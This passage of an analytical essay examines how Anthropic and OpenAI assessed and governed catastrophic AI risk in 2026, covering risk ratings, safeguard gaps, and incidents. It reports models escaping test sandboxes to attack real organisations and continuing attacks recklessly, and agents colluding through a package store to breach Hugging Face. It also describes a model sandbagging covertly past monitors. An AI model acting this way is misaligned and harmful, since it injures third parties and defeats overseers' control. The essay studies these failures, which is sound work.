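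Two weeks later the rewritten policy extended the exercise to the other threat models. The first report under the new rules, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, presented "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that only Anthropic's staff used. In April, Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic published the second full report in August.

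### Four ratings and no visible total

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but no higher than "low" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

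The February ratings come from Anthropic's own summary table, and the August ratings come from a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, also reported the change for misalignment. The blog post says two ratings rose, the one for misalignment and the one for non-novel weapons, where Anthropic had found a long gap in its safeguards. It says automated R&D stayed at "low", but the February rating was "very low", so three of the four ratings seem to have risen.

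The February and August misalignment ratings cover slightly different harms. In February, Anthropic included harm that a model causes inadvertently, such as an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. The August threat model leaves out honest mistakes and careless code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the August document. The rating rose even though the definition had become narrower in this respect, so the rise might have been larger under February's definition.

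Neither set of ratings includes a total. The February table has a row labelled "Overall risk assessment", but each entry in it covers one threat model, and the introduction has the same usage: "For each risk category, we present our overall risk assessment." Below the table, Anthropic states that risks are low "for each of our priority threat models" and then concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. The report's section on the overall risk assessment and the balance of risk and benefit takes up less than a page of a report of more than a hundred pages, since that section, the next one and the appendices all start on page 91.

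The cybersecurity post on the August report likewise rates each of the four threat models but gives no combined rating. Anthropic's version history describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", yet the February report gives its ratings in words. That report considers all the company's models together, but it gives no combined rating for the four ways they could cause a catastrophe, at least in its summary.

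Weighing risks against benefits requires some view of the total risk. Anthropic's executives may well have formed one, but readers cannot tell from four separate ratings what total the executives accepted.

Nor could a reader work out the total by adding the ratings up, even if they were numbers, because the threat models depend on one another. Anthropic's February report treats sabotage as serious if it would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and gives automated R&D as a source of such catastrophes. To take invented figures, suppose the chance of a catastrophe from automated R&D is 2% and the chance of successful sabotage is 10%. If sabotage raises the likelihood of catastrophe by half, it adds:

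10% × 50% × 2% = 0.1%

Whoever estimates the sabotage risk therefore needs the automated R&D estimate first. If that estimate is too low by a factor of five, the estimate of the added risk from sabotage will be too low by the same factor. There was reason to worry about this in February, because METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated R&D.

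A total across the four would still omit cyberattacks, which have no threat model in the policy. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with the risk. The cybersecurity post similarly complains that cyber capability influenced much of the August report but had no chapter or rating.

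### How the August report breaks down misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 divides misalignment risk into parts, makes a claim about each part and uses the claims to reach a rating. This is the company's most explicit attempt at an aggregate estimate, although it covers only one of the four threat models. The report mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally.

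Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

The first step separates the risk by how the harm comes about:

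misalignment risk = risk from listed routes + risk from unlisted routes + risk from engineered misalignment

The eight listed routes include doing deliberately poor work on safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help future models, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions at other AI developers or in governments. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that someone causes on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The other two terms cover misalignment that nobody intended.

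The next step divides the risk from the listed routes into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to believe exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so the company would expect to see it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product of three factors:

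risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic does not put numbers on these factors. It supports its conclusion with claims in words, some of which cover two factors at once.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
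| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3); no separate claim about the harm | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers the unlisted routes. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. It is not a term in the sum, but several of the other claims depend on the models lacking these capabilities.

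The breakdown lets an approver who disagrees with the final rating identify the claim they reject and ask how much the rating depends on it, which a table of four ratings does not allow. Mowshowitz accepts the equations as true by definition but doubts how useful they are, since nobody knows how to measure the expected harm from individual computations and add it up.

### Where the argument is weakest

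Claim 3 needs the most support, because the argument about unknown pervasive misalignment depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence, none of which is enough alone to support a rating of "very unlikely". It rates the problem "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in training models to misbehave and on an examination of how it trained the current models.

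Together they could reach it if they were independent, but they may share a weakness, as two filters trained on the same examples can. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests are both reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown some sign of misalignment.

That assumption is Claim 1. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic lists this dependence among the limitations of its assessment.

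The invented numbers in the table below show how much depends on it. "Harm" is the chance that misalignment leads to a catastrophe if nobody prevents it.

| Kind of misalignment | Risk if Claim 1 is true | Risk if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.2% × 10% = 0.02% | 100% × 0.2% × 50% = 0.10% |
| Unknown pervasive | 1% × 10% × 40% = 0.04% | 5% × 10% × 90% = 0.45% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% × 2% × 10% = 0.02% | 20% × 2% × 50% = 0.20% |
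| Total | 0.08% | 0.75% |

If the people writing the estimate are 90% confident in Claim 1, the total is 90% × 0.08% + 10% × 0.75%, or about 0.15%. Their 10% doubt about Claim 1 nearly doubles the estimate, and about half of the total comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. Anyone approving the estimate needs to know how confident the writers are in Claim 1, and the word "unlikely" is too vague for that.

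Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. He notes that most of the evidence comes from tests, and a model might behave differently when it recognises one. He is also concerned that a company that knows what it will measure tends to improve the measurements rather than what they are meant to measure. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and printed the review in the report, and Mowshowitz points out that Claude raised the same concern there.

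He rejects Claim 6 outright. If pervasive misalignment is present but unknown, the company has missed something its tests should have revealed, so it seems odd to expect the same company to be somewhat likely to prevent the harm. Anthropic could reply that someone can stop harmful behaviour without understanding its cause, as a bank can block a fraudulent payment without knowing that an employee is corrupt. Even so, accepting the claim requires some confidence in safeguards in a case where the company's understanding of its models has turned out to be wrong.

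On Claim 7, Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic can infer much about unlisted routes from dealing with eight listed ones, because it designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He compares this to testing a model on its own training examples. A fairer test would be to have other people devise new routes after the safeguards were in place and see how many the safeguards covered. Anthropic's equation includes a term for unlisted routes, but Anthropic has little basis for deciding how large that term should be.

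Mowshowitz's simplest objection is to Claim 8. The terms in the equation add together and none can be negative, so the total must be at least as large as its largest term. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total cannot be "very low". The low expected harm in Claims 2 and 4 does not create this problem, because Anthropic still has to multiply it by the share of harm that nobody prevents, whereas Claim 8 already describes the risk that remains.

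The objection holds if "low" and "very low" are separate bands on one scale. Anthropic could answer that "low" in Claim 8 meant "low or less", so that risk might be small enough to fit within a "very low" total. Numerical limits for the two words would settle the question.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument implied that the risk from the listed routes was very low, but the company chose "low" out of caution and because it had become less certain. The cybersecurity post also says Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

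According to the post, the main reason for the change was a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic had also found cases in its own evaluations where models gained access to outside systems without permission. It examines these cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK test when it published the Risk Report.

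There is a good case for the higher rating. A formal argument covers only the doubts its authors thought to include, and a surprising incident is evidence that they may have missed some. If the company had waited for a full investigation before raising the rating, it would have published an estimate it already had reason to distrust. Mowshowitz disputes several of the claims, but he would have chosen "low" even if he accepted them all and the engineered risk were very low, because the whole model could be wrong.

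Because the company added a margin for uncertainty, the final rating no longer follows from the argument. Readers can examine Claims 1 to 8, but they cannot see how large the margin is or what would justify removing it. If the next argument also supports a "very low" rating, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will have to decide whether the margin still applies, and the policy sets no rule for that decision.

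## Anthropic: two gaps that fell outside the estimates

In August 2026 Anthropic also corrected one of its February ratings. It had called the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and it now judges that the risk at that time was "low". When Anthropic made the February estimate, it had not noticed that one of its main safeguards was not running on a large channel.

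### Eleven months without biological filters

The safeguard was a set of classifiers, which read the traffic to and from a model and block help with biological weapons. The channel was Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reconstructs the gap from the August report:

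- May 2025: Anthropic releases its first models with the classifiers. A setting meant only for internal use turns off blocking for all traffic from the feedback platforms. It also turns off the logging, so nobody receives a record of what the classifiers would have caught.
- February 2026: Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report. The gap is about nine months old, and the report does not treat the platforms as a source of risk.
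- April 2026: The gap ends. By now roughly 50,000 people have had about 133 million exchanges with the models.
- August 14, 2026: Anthropic discloses the gap and corrects the February rating.

Only the vendors had vetted these people. Many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat models, and Anthropic acknowledges that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. The great majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

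Anthropic had no logs of blocked requests, so it had to use the raw transcripts. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that a person had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

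The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence. Red-teamers ask for dangerous content as part of their job, so real misuse would be hardest to recognise there, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. Finding nothing clearly concerning in a random sample of that size is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 concerning transcripts in the full set.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But short conversations can add up, and the average person on the platforms had about 2,660 exchanges. Elsewhere, the report argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the steps towards a weapon can look harmless one request at a time.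 A search that judges each message separately is poorly suited to finding that pattern. Anthropic is probably still right that nothing came of the gap, because so few people want to build such a weapon, but the transcript review supports that conclusion less firmly than the figure of 133 million exchanges might suggest.

Even a perfect review would not have made the February rating correct, because a rating describes the risk at the time, and in February many lightly vetted people had access to models without the classifiers. The correction is an unusually direct example of a company taking responsibility for an old estimate.

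Anthropic also inferred "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is a reason for a higher rating even after the repair. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and operate on a large scale.

The August report gives other examples. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In another case, an employee whose AI use fell outside the company's monitoring started agents that ran without the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed because one deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake.

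### Test environments connected to the internet

The second gap involved cybersecurity tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

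In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but "a misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

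The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the search began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything themselves.

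Anthropic called the review proactive, and it did begin without a complaint from any victim, but critics in Congress stressed that the company had needed a prompt from a competitor. Representative Greg Casar led a request for information on August 10, and Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that nothing in it suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He complained that the company had not released the logs, so outsiders could not test its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks. He also asked again whether anyone had collected the network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

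Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were only three incidents. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search far beyond its cybersecurity tests, to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as severe.

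Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September assessment. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

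METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission to question employees in confidence. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a broader arrangement that gives METR's researchers access to Anthropic's internal systems.

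Anthropic has continued to find smaller problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal real-world impact.

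### Strong safeguards in the wrong places

Anthropic had safeguards that could probably have stopped much of this, but they were not running where the problems occurred. On the feedback platforms, the classifiers never had a chance to block dangerous biology. Anthropic later tested the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents. It had deliberately left such filters out of the original tests to measure what the models could do without them. The July account acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and containment depended on another company's configuration.

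As in the worked example, a team's figure for its safeguard can be correct for the requests that pass through it and still lead to a wrong total. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think it quite likely that their requests had never passed through the classifiers at all.

Better coverage would not have solved every problem in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, they also treated the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

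A third failure in the August report involved a collection of transcripts showing AI misbehaviour, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of its training data. Anthropic's explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes poor communication between its teams, technical errors, and filters that had been misconfigured for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". The Next Web reports that Claude, in its review of the August report, criticised one section for relying on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly.

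### Who could have noticed

Anthropic has given a partial answer for the cybersecurity tests. Either company could have checked the internet connections before the tests began, watched the runs as they happened or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". In such a culture, an organisation studies what went wrong without assigning personal fault, which makes people more willing to report mistakes. But this doesn't establish who was supposed to verify that the environment was sealed, and in its July account Anthropic doesn't name a team in either company that had the job.

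Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how the task could be missed even when security was a priority. In early April, the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took precedence over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The earliest of the three incidents reported in July also happened in April. The company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

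Responsibility for the feedback platforms is more a matter of inference. The setting was meant for internal use, so whoever applied it to the platforms may have thought of contractors' work as internal. The safeguards team may have assumed that the classifiers covered everyone outside the company. If so, each group understood its own part reasonably. The safeguards team could have found the gap by comparing the number of alerts from each channel. Red-teamers were asking for dangerous content on the platforms, so the lack of any alerts there should have looked strange. The February report's drafters could have found the gap by listing every route by which people reach the models and asking for evidence that the classifiers ran on each one. Either executive could have asked for the same list before approving the report.

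An outside reviewer would have had less chance. METR's review of the February report covered automated R&D, not weapons, and its two later reviews also concerned other parts of Anthropic's risk assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on the text of the August report. A reviewer can find a weak argument that way, but has little chance of discovering a channel that the report overlooked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but for a different threat model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August one.

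Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another. They should also monitor each run and stop it if the model goes beyond the agreed scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. However, the August 31 announcement does not specify who at Anthropic must confirm that a partner has sealed the environment before a test begins.

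## OpenAI: findings by category and an advisory group

OpenAI judges a model's risk one category at a time, by whether the model has crossed a threshold in that category. The thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, appears to still be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in September it applied the version 2 thresholds to a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

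The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds in each of three Tracked Categories.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
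| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

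A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### From two reports to a decision

1. Staff run automated capability evaluations and compile the results into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as expert red-teaming. If the model is below every threshold, the group may recommend no further action.
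3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
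6. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The Board can reverse it.

Approval is the most clearly assigned of the three jobs, because the framework names one person to accept residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. OpenAI's Board has more explicit power here than Anthropic's does.

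It is less clear who combines the findings into one estimate. The advisory group assesses residual risk within the tracked categories, using reports that staff prepare. OpenAI (2025) described its preparedness team as identifying, forecasting and quantifying potential catastrophic risks, so that team could presumably combine the findings. The Head of Preparedness, who coordinates this work, would be a natural choice, but OpenAI's framework doesn't give the post that task or the power to block a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its legal obligations, lists the Head of Preparedness only among the officers who may propose changes to it, and doesn't name the holder.

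The chief executive may have to account for a decision to the Board committee, and OpenAI publishes its findings for major releases. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI's rules, like Anthropic's, set no consequence for an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

### Three findings and no total

No step in the process combines the residual risks from the three categories. The closest provision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase "the overall risk of severe harm". The framework has no method for estimating that overall risk and doesn't require an estimate for an ordinary release.

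Some risks are outside the three categories. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it considers the risk plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Even a severe risk doesn't qualify if nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI studies some of the excluded risks as Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Version 2 also moved persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's other policies.

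The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a broader scope, which includes harmful manipulation, loss of control, and risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI still decides whether to accept the residual risk by reviewing the tiers for each category.

When a company sets a threshold in advance, everyone knows what a test result will lead to, which makes it harder for the company to explain away an inconvenient finding just before a release. OpenAI's design also avoids the problem of adding up unlike harms. Version 2 dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because OpenAI had not used them in its work, and levels that never change a decision may only give the appearance of measurement.

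The design misses the combined risk from categories that each fall just below their thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model narrowly misses High in all three categories and each carries a 0.2% yearly risk of severe harm. The total is about 0.6%, but the model has triggered no safeguards. Aviation regulators can check failure conditions separately because they derived each limit from an acceptable total. OpenAI defines its thresholds by a model's abilities, and the framework doesn't connect them to a total.

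OpenAI also gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize". The advisory group considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, so the same safeguards could be sufficient one year and insufficient another. The categories affect one another. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with strong cyber abilities that can also act on its own for long periods might bypass monitoring and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". A cybersecurity finding can therefore change how much confidence the biological finding deserves. To address this, the framework sensibly requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale, but it doesn't require anyone to revise the other estimates.

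### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see the models' full abilities and was relying on a sealed test environment, or sandbox, to contain them.

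The agents could still install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. They used Artifactory as a message board to share passwords and methods, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents looked for answers at Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

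OpenAI's technical report of August 26 shows that staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
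| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | They rebuilt it and blocked the known routes, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

On July 17, after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

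OpenAI does not state what each group assumed, but its account suggests how those assumptions combined. The evaluators could remove the models' safeguards because they expected the sandbox to contain the models. The sandbox gave agents shared credentials for Artifactory, which was reasonable if the agents used it only to install software. The company monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these tests. The people who led the July 5 response repaired a compromised server without knowing that agents had been coordinating through it, so they restarted the tests with the same models and incentives.

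OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The Preparedness Framework has the same difficulty with risks that cross its categories. An alignment researcher might have seen agents cooperating without permission, where a security engineer saw a flaw to patch.

The framework probably would not have caught the problem either. Its main reviews cover deployments, and the research model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI can bring a review forward if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, but a test doesn't normally need its own assessment of residual risk. The damage was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI ran the test to learn what safeguards a release would need, and the test itself created the danger, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity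 evaluations.

### Who can now stop a run

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The technical report also covers decisions about isolating systems and notifying outsiders. Both documents describe the rules in general terms and name no person or role.

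Monitors now page researchers and security staff when a model's reasoning or actions look dangerous. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule was not yet in place on June 27, when the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but after studying the incident OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the test overstates their performance. People had also received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if they had responded differently. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the better monitors.

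The Safety Advisory Group and the Board's committee helped review the repairs. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

### GPT-6 Astra goes through the process

The framework was tested again within weeks, when OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and monitoring of every task in which Astra acted as an agent. The threshold worked as its supporters would want, because OpenAI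 slowed its work after a preliminary finding instead of waiting for proof.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework requires. For a Critical cyber model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue, which complies if those controls count as the Critical standard. But version 2 of the framework describes only the High standard in detail, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It does not appear to have published an update, so outsiders have no separate standard to check the controls against.

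OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with these findings, published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Category | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Broke into the official version of a browser after 41 hours in all, and took control of a well-defended operating system within 12, with no expert guidance |
| Biological and chemical | High | Passed three of four thresholds for High and none of four for Critical |
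| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was under the threshold |

The cyber evidence was mixed. Irregular, the outside firm that also tests Anthropic's models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the higher level. Averaging the results might have hidden the most worrying one, but a single convincing demonstration is enough to meet a threshold.

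OpenAI acknowledged that it had difficulty setting the Critical thresholds for its three new biological tests, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In an older test, in which a model predicts how well modified viruses will package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. A slightly different threshold could have changed that result, though OpenAI bases the category on all the evidence rather than any single score.

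The internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The published summary describes those safeguards at length but does not rate the remaining risk in any category or give a total, so readers cannot tell how much residual risk the leadership accepted.

OpenAI discloses some limits in coverage. Its monitor for misaligned behaviour does not run on one of Astra's customer interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, the monitor can flag some requests but cannot automatically pause the conversation. An approver can take these known gaps into account, unlike Anthropic's gap on the feedback platforms, which went unnoticed for eleven months.

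Some of the safeguards are also more likely than others to fail independently. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biological requests separately from training the classifiers that check for them, so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. But the same two-stage monitor screens for both biological and cyber misuse. A flaw in its design could raise the risk in both categories at once, and a review that assesses each category separately could record it as two modest problems.

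A bigger common cause is that Astra might be able to hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed it to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

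If Astra had sandbagged in its real evaluations, the findings of "below Critical" in biology and "below High" in self-improvement could both be too low. OpenAI has reasons to doubt that it did. OpenAI had to tell Astra to sandbag, and in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In its High biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which keeps them from lowering the measured ability, but it doesn't correct for deliberate wrong answers. Sandbagging is only a Research Category, so it has no finding of its own in the decision, even though the other findings depend on whether the model sandbagged.

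### The dismissals of October 2026

An advisory group can judge only what people tell it, so it matters whether staff feel free to disagree. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

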